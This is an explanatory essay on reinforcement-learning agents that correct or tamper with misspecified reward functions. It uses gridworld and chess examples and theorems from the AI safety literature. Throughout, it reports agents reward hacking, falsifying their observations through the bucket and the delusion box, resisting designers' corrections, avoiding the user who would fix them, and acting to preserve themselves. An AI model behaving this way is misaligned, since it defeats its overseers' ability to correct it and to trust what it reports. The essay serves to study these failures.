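# Agents That Correct Misspecified Reward Functions: Better Outcomes or Unpredictable Behaviour

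## What it means for an agent to correct its reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The designers supply the rule that produces the score, called the reward function, and training pushes the program towards whatever behaviour scores highest. Often the rule leaves out part of what the designers want. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of a designer who wants traffic to flow and rewards high mean velocity, but may end up with vehicles that block the highway on-ramps. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that scores well under the reward function but serves the designers' aims badly.

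People usually correct a reward function by watching the trained program, editing the function to remove the bad incentive, and training again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this is slow and requires expertise many people lack, which raises the question of whether the program could do some of the correcting itself. If it corrects well, its designers get something better than they asked for. But the program then pursues an objective they did not write, and they may find it harder to predict what it will do.

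### A garden with a bucket in it

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments built at the AI company DeepMind. One of them, a tomato-watering task, is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms needed here. The world is a grid of cells, ten by ten at most, with tomato plants in some of them. A program, called the agent, occupies one cell, and its actions are to move left, right, up or down, one move per time step. The state is the full condition of the world at a given moment, including where the agent is and which tomatoes are wet. The agent waters a tomato by moving onto its cell. Each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step, so a neglected plant has about a 95 per cent chance of drying out over the 100 steps of an episode, and the agent has to keep returning to water the plants.

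The observation function, which includes the agent's sensors, maps the state to the observation the agent receives. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and the agent's objective is to maximize the total. In the garden, the reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered.

When the agent enters the cell that contains a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered, although no plant has changed. The reward function still counts the same way, but its input is false. This is observation tampering, in which the agent changes the inputs to the reward function but not the function itself. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that computes the reward in order to score more.

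Leike and colleagues judge the agent by a second function, hidden from the agent, that measures how many tomatoes are actually wet. The hidden function represents the intended reward, and the visible one is the proxy reward. Outside a toy world, nobody has the intended reward as a formula. It exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and the designer has no more access to it than the agent does.

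### When a proxy is misspecified

A proxy can differ from the intended reward and do no harm. If it pays double for everything, the same policies come out on top. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore define misspecification by its consequences. Write $r$ for the intended reward, $\hat r$ for the proxy, $\pi^*_r$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the policies that are best under each, and $J_r(\pi)$ for the total intended reward a policy can expect to earn (with later rewards counting for less). The proxy is misspecified if

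$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r).$$

In words, the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less of the intended reward than the best available policy would. Whether a proxy meets this definition depends on the environment. Rewarding tomatoes that look watered is adequate in a garden without a bucket, but the designer in the story did not know the garden had one.

In some domains, people can specify the reward exactly. Chess is the standard example. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to all others, which fully captures the goal. In most other domains, the reward function leaves something out, and a common omission is a penalty for damage the agent does along the way. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. In the grid version by Leike and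 colleagues, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal and has to push a box out of the way. The hidden function subtracts 5 if the box ends up along a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, positions from which the agent cannot return it to its starting place. The visible reward includes neither penalty.

The other error is to include something in the reward function that doesn't belong there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an example in which an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. In the second case, a healthier ice cream would suit her far better than more vegetables, and an assistant that rewards vegetables for their own sake has mistaken a means for an end.

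That mistake can be serious, as their three-state example shows. In the "common state" the agent gets a reward of 0. It can try to move on, but each try succeeds only with a small probability ε. It then reaches the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1, and can either stay there or continue to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. If M is 100 and ε is 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average possible.

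Suppose the proxy gives a reward of M/20, here 5, at the instrumental goal, which seems reasonable because that goal lies on the way to something good. Under the proxy, going round earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The best policy for the proxy therefore walks to this halfway point and stays there. Under the intended reward, it receives −1 at every step forever, the worst average possible in the example.

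Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $V_*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there under the best policy. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, up to shifting and rescaling, it equals $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$. For any minimum degree above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best for a proxy with at least that degree of conflation earns −1. Because M and ε are chosen after the minimum degree, a sufficiently small error may still be harmless in a given environment. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and there are low-reward stepping stones that the agent can occupy as often as it likes. They cite, for example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained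 on a learned reward function climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and then stayed on the top rung.

Designers sometimes reward means on purpose, because frequent small rewards speed up learning. The error can also come from human feedback. People asked to choose between two short stretches of behaviour tend to favour the one that ends in a more promising position, but a standard learning method assumes that they judged only what happened within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method recovers the value function instead of the reward, which is the greatest possible conflation of means and ends.

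An agent corrects a reward function by adding a term if the designer forgot a penalty, or by removing one if the designer rewarded a means as if it were an end.

### Four things "correcting" can mean

An agent may keep an estimate of the intended reward and revise it as evidence arrives, an approach called estimation here. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that learn this way from user-supplied data and observe that, at least conceptually, such agents do without an implemented reward function. A gardening agent of this sort could treat "reward for tomatoes that look wet" as a clue that its designers like wet tomatoes.

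Rewriting is more drastic because the agent changes the code or parameters that compute its reward. Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, which are designs for programs that can alter any part of their own source code, including the reward function.

An agent may also propose a correction and leave the decision to a person. Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. A better genie, uncertain what the king really wanted, would have asked "are you really sure? even food?" before doing much damage, and the king would then have amended the wish himself.

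Finally, a training procedure can correct the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method that starts with a human-written reward function and adds a correction term fitted to human preferences between pairs of runs. The agent only supplies the behaviour that people compare, so "the agent corrects its reward" describes this loosely, though people do use the phrase.

Only rewriting is self-modification in the strict sense. Reinforcement learning ordinarily treats the agent and its environment as separate, interacting only through actions and observations. But as Leike and colleagues point out, a real agent is a program on a computer, and the computer is part of the environment, so an action may change the program that chose it. The change need not affect the reward. In another of their gridworlds, the agent can drink whisky, after which it acts at random most of the time.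 An estimating agent runs the same program before and after it learns something, because updating is part of that program. It would be modifying itself if it altered its own rule for updating. With a proposal, the human has authority over the change, even if the agent carries out the edit once it has permission. With a training procedure, the change comes from outside the agent.

### Repair and tampering as the same act

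A gridworld from Everitt and colleagues shows that a good change to a reward function may differ little from a bad one. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two cells hold the reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by walking onto its cell. The designers want diamonds and no rocks in the goal area, so the intended setting is −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds.

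In the 2021 paper, the reward function starts out wrong and favours rocks over diamonds. An agent that steps on the rock cell changes the reward for rocks from +1 to −1, which is the right value. In the notes to the code for the same task, in DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* repository, the parameters start out correct, so the same step changes −1 to +1 and lets the agent earn reward by bringing in rocks. Whether the step is a repair or tampering depends only on whether it brings the reward function closer to the intended one.

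The agent's motive also does not determine whether a change corrects the reward function. In the version that starts out wrong, an agent that simply maximises the reward it receives does best by getting both parameters to +1 and collecting everything. To do so, it flips the diamond parameter from −1 to +1, which happens to be correct. The agent has tampered, because it changed the reward in order to score more, but it has also reduced the number of wrong parameters from two to one.

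Everitt and colleagues use a procedural test instead. Designers expect the implemented reward function to end up matching the intended one if certain conditions hold. In this gridworld, a user stands on one cell and sets both parameters correctly when the agent passes. The conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the parameter cells. An agent that breaks a condition and thereby influences the reward function has tampered, even if the result is an improvement. An observer can check this without knowing the intended reward, but the test does not measure whether the outcome got better. For that, designers need a measure of how close the new reward function is to the intended one. Comparing the reward values is a poor measure, because in the three-state example a proxy can be off by only 6 at a single state, on a scale that runs to 100, and still produce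 the worst possible behaviour. A better measure is how well the new function's best policy does by the intended reward.

The agent cannot make that comparison because it does not observe the intended reward. In the garden example, Leike and colleagues ask how the agent should know that the bucket cell is a trick on its sensors and not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once.

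### Three parts of predictability

Designers may worry for different reasons that a self-correcting agent will be unpredictable. One is that its objective may not stay fixed. An agent whose objective changes halfway may undo its own work. Everitt and colleagues describe one that pushes rocks into the goal area for a while and then, once the reward favours diamonds, clears them out again. The objective is only partly fixed when an agent estimates the intended reward, because the agent always aims to do well by that reward but may greatly revise its best guess at what the reward is.

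A changing objective can still be predictable if the designers can forecast the changes. The user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid always sets the parameters to the same values, so anyone who knows that the agent will pass the user also knows what it will pursue afterwards. Forecasting gets harder when the agent engages in rigging, which means that its own actions influence which reward function a learning process settles on. Whether an agent that can rewrite its reward function would change or protect it is a theoretical question.

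The remaining question is how much behaviour changes when the reward changes a little, and even a completely fixed objective doesn't guarantee that the change will be small. In the three-state example, with M at 100 and ε at 1/100, we can slowly raise the proxy reward at the instrumental goal from its true value of −1. The best policy for the proxy still goes round until that reward reaches about 0.99. Just past that point, the best policy is to stop halfway for ever, and the intended reward per step falls from 0.97 to −1. A designer who compared the reward functions on either side of that point would have little reason to expect such different agents.

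The same sensitivity makes small repairs worth attempting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a proxy may yield a very poor policy yet need corrections on only a few transitions, the single steps from one state to the next. In the tomato garden, for example, if the agent gets no reward for time spent under the bucket and everything else stays the same, its best policy is to water the tomatoes. If the cell had held a sprinkler, the same edit would have steered the agent away from the best policy in the garden.

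## What theory says about an agent that can rewrite its own reward

Whether an agent would rewrite its reward function depends on which function it uses to judge the result. If it uses the new function, it can do no better than to choose one that gives maximum reward to everything. But an agent that uses its current function would usually count that rewrite as a loss, because it would stop working for the things the current function rewards. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built a model and proved what each kind of agent does in it.

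### Actions that choose the next reward function

Everitt and colleagues make the agent's action at each step a pair:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

Here $\check a_t$ is an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and $u_{t+1}$ is the function that will guide the agent at the next step. An agent that picks $u_{t+1} = u_t$ does not modify itself. The function $u$ is the paper's "utility function", which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history of actions and observations so far. If that number is the latest reward, the model becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so $u$ serves as the reward function here.

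The agent may pick any function at any step, which is far more freedom than a real agent is likely to have. The paper allows this because if an agent with this much freedom leaves its objective alone, one with less freedom will too. It measures performance by $u_1$, the function the agent starts with, and assumes that $u_1$ captures what the designers want.

The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its reward function with the constant 1.

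The paper gives no numbers for this example, so suppose that honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by a tenth. A steady reward of 1 per step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and honest play is worth half that, or 5.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent can value an action in three ways, according to the function it scores the future with and the policy it expects to be acting. Write $h_k$ for the history up to step $k$, leaving out the record of any rewrites. The value $Q_t$ of an action at step $t$ is then one of the following:

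$$Q_t^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb E_{\text{now}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb E_{\text{now}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb E_{\text{next}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$\mathbb E_{\text{now}}$ averages over futures in which the agent keeps following its present policy, whatever happens to the reward function. $\mathbb E_{\text{next}}$ averages over futures in which the agent responds to a rewrite as it actually would, by switching to the policy that is best for the new function. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it has just picked, $u_{k+1}$. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step by $u_t$, their function at the time of deciding.

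In the chess example, the current move is the same whether or not the agent rewrites anything, so we can count from the next step. The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 10 and honest play at 5, so it types the command. The paper's Theorem 14 generalises this. Since no function in the model can give a reward above 1 per step, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a policy that always picks the constant 1 reaches that ceiling whatever else it does. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds even for a hedonistic agent that predicts how the rewrite will change its later behaviour. They see this incentive in agents that, like reinforcement learners, are built to maximise the reward of each step as it comes.

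It is hard to predict what such an agent will do next, because every chess move now scores the same. In the worst case the paper describes, the agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting its reward, and people could find it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. The paper leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite. It expects to go on playing chess under its present policy and scores the games by its present function, so it calculates a value of 5 whether or not it makes the rewrite. Theorem 15 proves that this indifference holds in general for policies that do not depend on past rewrites. Because the agent has no reason to avoid the rewrite, it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

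The realistic agent predicts that a successor with a constant reward function would have no reason to play well. If the successor's careless moves earn 0.1 per step under the agent's current reward function, the rewrite is worth 1. Continuing to play chess is worth 5, so the agent keeps playing. This is current-reward evaluation, in which the agent judges every future by its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed.

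Theorem 16 shows that the realistic agent's refusal is general. If the agent's first policy is the best available by $u_1$, then every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are best by $u_1$. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent were about to choose a successor that would act worse, by $u_1$, after some observation, the expected value of that choice would be lower, because the model gives every observation nonzero probability. Keeping the present policy would then score strictly higher, which contradicts the assumption that the agent was choosing the best action. The successor must therefore be as good as the original by $u_1$, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's own choice.

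The theorem allows harmless changes. A realistic agent may rewrite its code to run faster, or adopt a function that gives every outcome half the value, because neither change makes its behaviour worse as measured by $u_1$. Designers therefore need not add a penalty for self-modification to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it may be hard to specify a penalty that allows only useful changes.

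### Earlier forms of the argument

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite its own code only after proving that making the rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility is typically the expected sum of future rewards. The program initially has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for a rewrite together with a proof that it meets this condition. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the first rewrite that passes is also provably better than waiting.

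This test also applies to the objective. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves the change useful according to the present one. If its axioms are sound, the machine could never prove that switching to the constant 1 in the chess example would be useful by that standard. Schmidhuber points out that the machine must also pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem means such improvements can exist even with unlimited computing power.

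Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued in prose that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self also pursues it, so it has a reason to keep that goal, whatever it is. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website Self-Aware Systems, describes a chess robot whose owner tries to make it value checkers too. The robot would resist because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

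Hibbard formalized the argument. In his model, a policy maps the history to an action and the policy to use next. He proves in Proposition 4 that the best such policy, $\pi^*$, always returns itself as the next policy. Suppose it switched to another policy $\pi'$ for a strict gain. Then $\pi'$ would be worth more than $\pi^*$ after some observation. But the two can then differ in value only through the action and next policy they return, and $\pi^*$ by definition returns the pair with the highest value, so $\pi'$ cannot be worth more.

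The proposition assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard finds this last condition reasonable, since a change that gains nothing isn't worth making. But it means he proved only that one optimal policy does not modify itself, and an agent that broke ties at random might follow a different one. Theorem 16 covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties. According to the 2016 paper, Hibbard's weaker statement is true even of the ignorant agent, which can ruin itself through self-modification.

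### Where the guarantee stops

Theorem 16 applies only to situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. It doesn't rule out a successor that would behave badly after a history the agent would never bring about. This is harmless in the model, since such histories don't occur.

A more serious limit is that the agent has to know what each rewrite does. In the model, it chooses a new function from labelled options with known effects. A real agent might have to discover that a certain file controls its objective, perhaps by editing that file. Everitt and colleagues name this prior knowledge as the next assumption to relax, and suggest replacing it with a general ability to learn what self-modifications do. The theorem also covers only changes to the reward function. It does not rule out observation tampering, such as altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

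Many existing learning algorithms do not meet the conditions for a realistic agent given in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). The agent must evaluate predicted futures by its current reward function, be able to predict how a self-modification would affect its later policy, and have a reward function that does not itself reward self-modification. Model-free agents do not meet the first condition, because they learn from experience how good each action is without predicting what it will lead to. Q-learning does not meet the second, because it rates each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action afterwards, whatever modification it has made. Learned reward functions may not meet the third, because they may reward self-modification.

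Perfect choice is another assumption, and a small departure from it can matter a great deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that always come within some small amount ε of the best attainable value. Such an agent, if it can modify itself, may by step $t$ have become worse by as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

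This happens because discounting gives little weight to losses far in the future, so an agent with a tolerance of ε may choose a successor that later loses much more than ε. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is 0.1 at the start, about 1 by step 23, and the maximum of 10 by step 45. An agent with the same tolerance that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.1.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent would decline this badly. Their analysis also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent as it changes, and they see the result as a reason for more research on such correction. Still, the result means that Theorem 16 gives a designer less assurance. A nearly perfect agent may be much less safe than a perfect one, because its mistakes can include choosing a worse version of itself.

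By contrast, if an agent optimises perfectly but its reward function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of a possible 10 with the same numbers. Self-modification does not raise this limit or make the loss grow with time, because the agent never chooses a successor that is worse according to its own slightly wrong function.

This bound can be too loose to rule out even the largest loss the environment permits. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the proxy reward was off by 6 at one state, so the bound would allow a loss of 12 per step, even though the best and worst possible averages in that environment are less than 2 apart.

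### When the rewrite on offer is a repair

So far, the original reward function has been correct and the rewrite bad. Now suppose the designers wanted the chess agent to give beginners instructive games but supplied a reward function that rewards winning. The agent finds a command that would install the intended function. A successor guided by the intended function would sometimes pass up a quick win, so it would score 0.4 per step under the old function instead of 0.5. The realistic agent therefore values the repair at 4 and honest play under the old function at 5, so it does not run the command.

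By the intended function, things look very different. Say that instructive play earns 0.6 a step by that standard and playing to win earns 0.2. The repair would then raise the value to the designers from 2 to 6. The realistic agent can know all of this and still refuse, because its own function gives no weight to what the designers intended. Here are the values that each agent assigns to its options:

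| Agent | Keep the old function | Install the constant 1 | Install the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The refusal does not depend on these particular numbers. If all of the proxy's best policies fall short under the intended reward, the best policy for the intended reward must score lower under the proxy. A realistic agent therefore rejects the repair its designers would most like it to make. It may accept a repair when policies tie for best under the proxy. For example, if a robot has two equally short routes across a room and only one passes a vase, adding a penalty for breaking the vase does not lower the robot's score under the old function.

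Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent will therefore resist if the designers got $u_1$ wrong and want to change it. They add that a realistic agent whose function changes as it learns will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected reward, and so end up with a wrong picture of the world as well as a wrong objective.

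The agent will give up only so much reward to resist correction. This limit doesn't appear in the 2016 model because the agent there loses no reward by keeping its function, and nobody else can change it. Suppose the chess agent's designers are about to install the intended function, and the agent can prevent this only by going without reward for some number of steps. Two steps without reward leave it with 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, which is still more than the 4 it would get after the correction, so it resists. Three steps leave it with about 3.65, so it allows the correction.

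*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) also cautions that the realistic agent's incentive to keep its reward function does not guarantee that it will, and presents simulations in which the agent fails to keep it. Omohundro's website mentions rare cases in which a system would agree to a change. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and one defeated in war might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. The chess agent would likewise accept the repair if the alternative were shutdown, because it values the repair at 4 and shutdown at 0. In all these cases, the agent still decides by its present reward function. It accepts the change because it would lose more by refusing, and it would accept a harmful change for the same reason.

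Current-reward evaluation gives the agent a fixed objective, which makes it easier to predict what the agent will pursue but also preserves the objective's errors. Dropping current-reward evaluation doesn't make the agent any better at recognising a repair. The hedonistic agent prefers the intended function to the old one, 6 to 5, but it prefers the constant 1 to both. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it would install the intended function only by luck. To choose a change because it repairs the reward function, an agent would have to compare the functions by the intended reward, which it cannot observe.

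Beliefs do not raise the same difficulty. Hibbard notes that an agent improves its model of the world by looking back at what it has observed, because it cannot use its present model to foresee that a different one would predict better. A chess agent that expects its opponent to castle learns that its prediction was wrong when the opponent does something else. Ordinary observations do not similarly show the agent that its reward function is wrong. For that, it would need evidence about what the designers intended and a reason to act on that evidence. One approach is to have the agent treat its supplied reward function as a clue to the intended one, and another is to have it defer to people.

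### Planning around a correction or ignoring it

Current-reward evaluation by itself does not settle whether an agent will resist correction. It fixes how the agent scores the future but not who the agent expects to be acting in it. Take the rocks-and-diamonds grid from the 2021 paper, and write $S_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the two reward parameters in force at that step. A standard agent tries to maximise the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so it gains by changing the parameters. An agent that uses current-reward evaluation at step $k$ maximises

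$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k),$$

where $m$ is the last step. It scores every later state by the parameters it has at step $k$. By the time it acts, those parameters are already set, so no action can improve them. To do this, the agent must be able to ask its reward function about situations it has only simulated, a requirement that Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call query access.

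Such an agent may still undo its own work if the parameters change, which the 2021 paper calls time-inconsistency (TI). The paper describes two ways of handling it. A "TI-considering" agent, which is the realistic agent again, takes into account that its future self will follow whatever parameters are in force then. A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses each action as if it would control all later actions and keep pursuing its present objective, even though its later actions will actually follow the later parameters.

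In the version of the grid where the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks, the TI-considering agent stays off the parameter cells but avoids the user, because the user's correction would make it collect diamonds, which would score poorly under its current function. The TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to seek out the parameter cells, but it has no reason to avoid the user, so if its route takes it past the user, the user corrects its reward function.

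The TI-ignoring agent values the future in much the same way as the ignorant agent of 2016, which judges by its present function and expects its present policy to continue. That indifference to change was a danger in the 2016 agent, which might damage itself without noticing, but in the TI-ignoring agent it allows the user to change the reward function. Everitt and colleagues took the idea for the TI-ignoring agent from Orseau and Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt, which plan as though the interruption would not affect their later behaviour.

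The designer of a TI-considering agent must either get the reward function right at the start or keep a way of changing it that the agent cannot easily block. Such an agent also guards its function against accidents and outsiders, which is useful if the function is correct. With a TI-ignoring agent, the designer can correct mistakes as they come up, but the agent will not protect a good function from being spoiled and has no reason to report a bad one. Everitt and colleagues therefore base the choice on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

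Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the reward for a state depends only on the state, not on which reward function is in force. The claim about TI-considering agents also requires that the reward function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise an agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions will not fully hold in many settings.

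Designers may also get one kind of agent without choosing it. The 2021 paper reports analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring, while some versions of a related algorithm, SARSA, may naturally be TI-considering. SARSA rates an action using the action the agent actually takes next, so its ratings can reflect a change in the agent's later behaviour. Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

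A TI-ignoring agent can also make a correction useless before it arrives, because it pursues only its present objective and does not prepare for a different one. While it is still collecting rocks, it might push the diamond into a corner from which it can never be moved. If the user then sets both parameters correctly, the agent will pursue the corrected objective but will be unable to move the diamond.

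## Why altering observations is easier to imagine than altering the reward

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has a reason to leave that function alone. But the function can only score the information that reaches it, so the agent may gain a great deal by falsifying that information. Everitt and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in a footnote that Theorem 16 does not cover this. They call it wireheading, meaning the subversion of evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and do not count it as self-modification.

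### Ten tomatoes

Suppose a garden has ten tomato plants and the reward at each step is the number that look watered. An agent that waters the plants keeps 7 wet on average, because the others dry out while it is elsewhere, so it earns 7 per step. It could instead earn 10 by rewriting the reward function to return 10 whatever happens, or by standing on the bucket square, from where every plant looks wet. In both cases it stops watering, and rain alone keeps only 2 plants wet.

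| Plan | Plants that are wet | Plants that look wet | Reward received | Score by the current function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watering | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Rewrite the reward to a constant 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Stand on the bucket square | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Either trick leaves the designers with five fewer wet plants. A hedonistic agent, which judges plans by the reward it will receive, rates both tricks equally. An agent that uses current-reward evaluation rejects the rewrite, because it predicts a garden with 2 wet-looking plants and scores that at 2. It accepts the bucket, because 10 is more than 7. It may know that eight plants are dry, but its reward function counts only the plants that look wet.

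The result doesn't depend on these numbers, because Theorem 16 implies that rewriting the reward function cannot gain the agent anything by the current function's standard. But an agent that can replace its real observations with any others can choose the ones its reward function scores highest, whatever the world is like. Drying plants therefore limit the reward for honest work but not the reward from using the bucket.

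### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a general version of the bucket. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a "delusion box" that stands between this world and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into the observation the agent receives:

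$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent chooses the function $d_t$, which maps observations to observations. Each action is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$ of a program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

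They then ask which of four agents would use it. All four plan perfectly and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation, so it programs the box to report 1. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $p$ per step. Honest work gives at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which allows for full reward if the box is not real. The agent will therefore use the box by the time $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If honest gardening earns 0.7 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 77 per cent confident that the box is real.

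The goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1 for reaching a goal, halved for every step of delay, and it judges success by its observations. It therefore programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and the fake sequence takes three, faking is worth 128 times as much, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, makes the box produce something predictable, because it would keep making wrong predictions about the real world.

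The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the environments that could have produced its history $h$. It gains little from the delusion box because it wrote the box's output itself. That output confirms at most that the world contains a delusion box, which is true of many different worlds. The agent can tell these worlds apart only by looking at what the inner environment produces, so it leaves its observations alone most of the time. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

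This exception does not help designers much. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised objectives, while people want agents for many other tasks. A gardening agent that waters a plant only when it will learn something from doing so would not do the job its owner wants. Schmidhuber's proof requirement would not help either, because a Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box, as Ring and Orseau note.

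The box also changes what the agent does in the rest of the world. Suppose the environment can alter the agent's code, and the only alternative to that code is a simple program that always reports a reward of 0. An agent with the box then receives 1 for exactly as long as its own code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It can do this well because it has to falsify only the reward and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its whole view of the world, so it may first look for a safe state. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Designers who understood all this could predict that the agent would protect itself, but they could not have predicted it from a goal about tomatoes.

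### Plainer reasons

Observation tampering is also easy to picture without this theory. Sensors are in the world, and Ring and Orseau expect any real agent to have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings. An agent can cover a camera lens without knowing anything about the program that computes its reward, but to rewrite its reward function, it has to find that program and work out what to change.

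Everitt and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, in which the agent sees only four cells. Each time it steps on a certain cell, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling all four cells in its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues count a change in what the agent observes as tampering if it pushes the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task outside the range the designers intended. An agent that turns its head also changes its view, but this isn't tampering.

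A changed observation also leaves the agent's goal recognisably the same. The agent under the bucket still pursues tomatoes that look wet, so its original objective explains why it went there. An agent that rewrites its reward to a constant 10 then pursues nothing in particular, and its old objective explains neither its later behaviour nor its decision to make the change. People also know altered observations from their own lives. Everitt and colleagues mention virtual-reality headsets, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares the problem to Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a device that gives its user the most pleasant delusions imaginable but makes them useless to the outside world. The paper argues that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, whereas an agent that values the state of the world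 would not.

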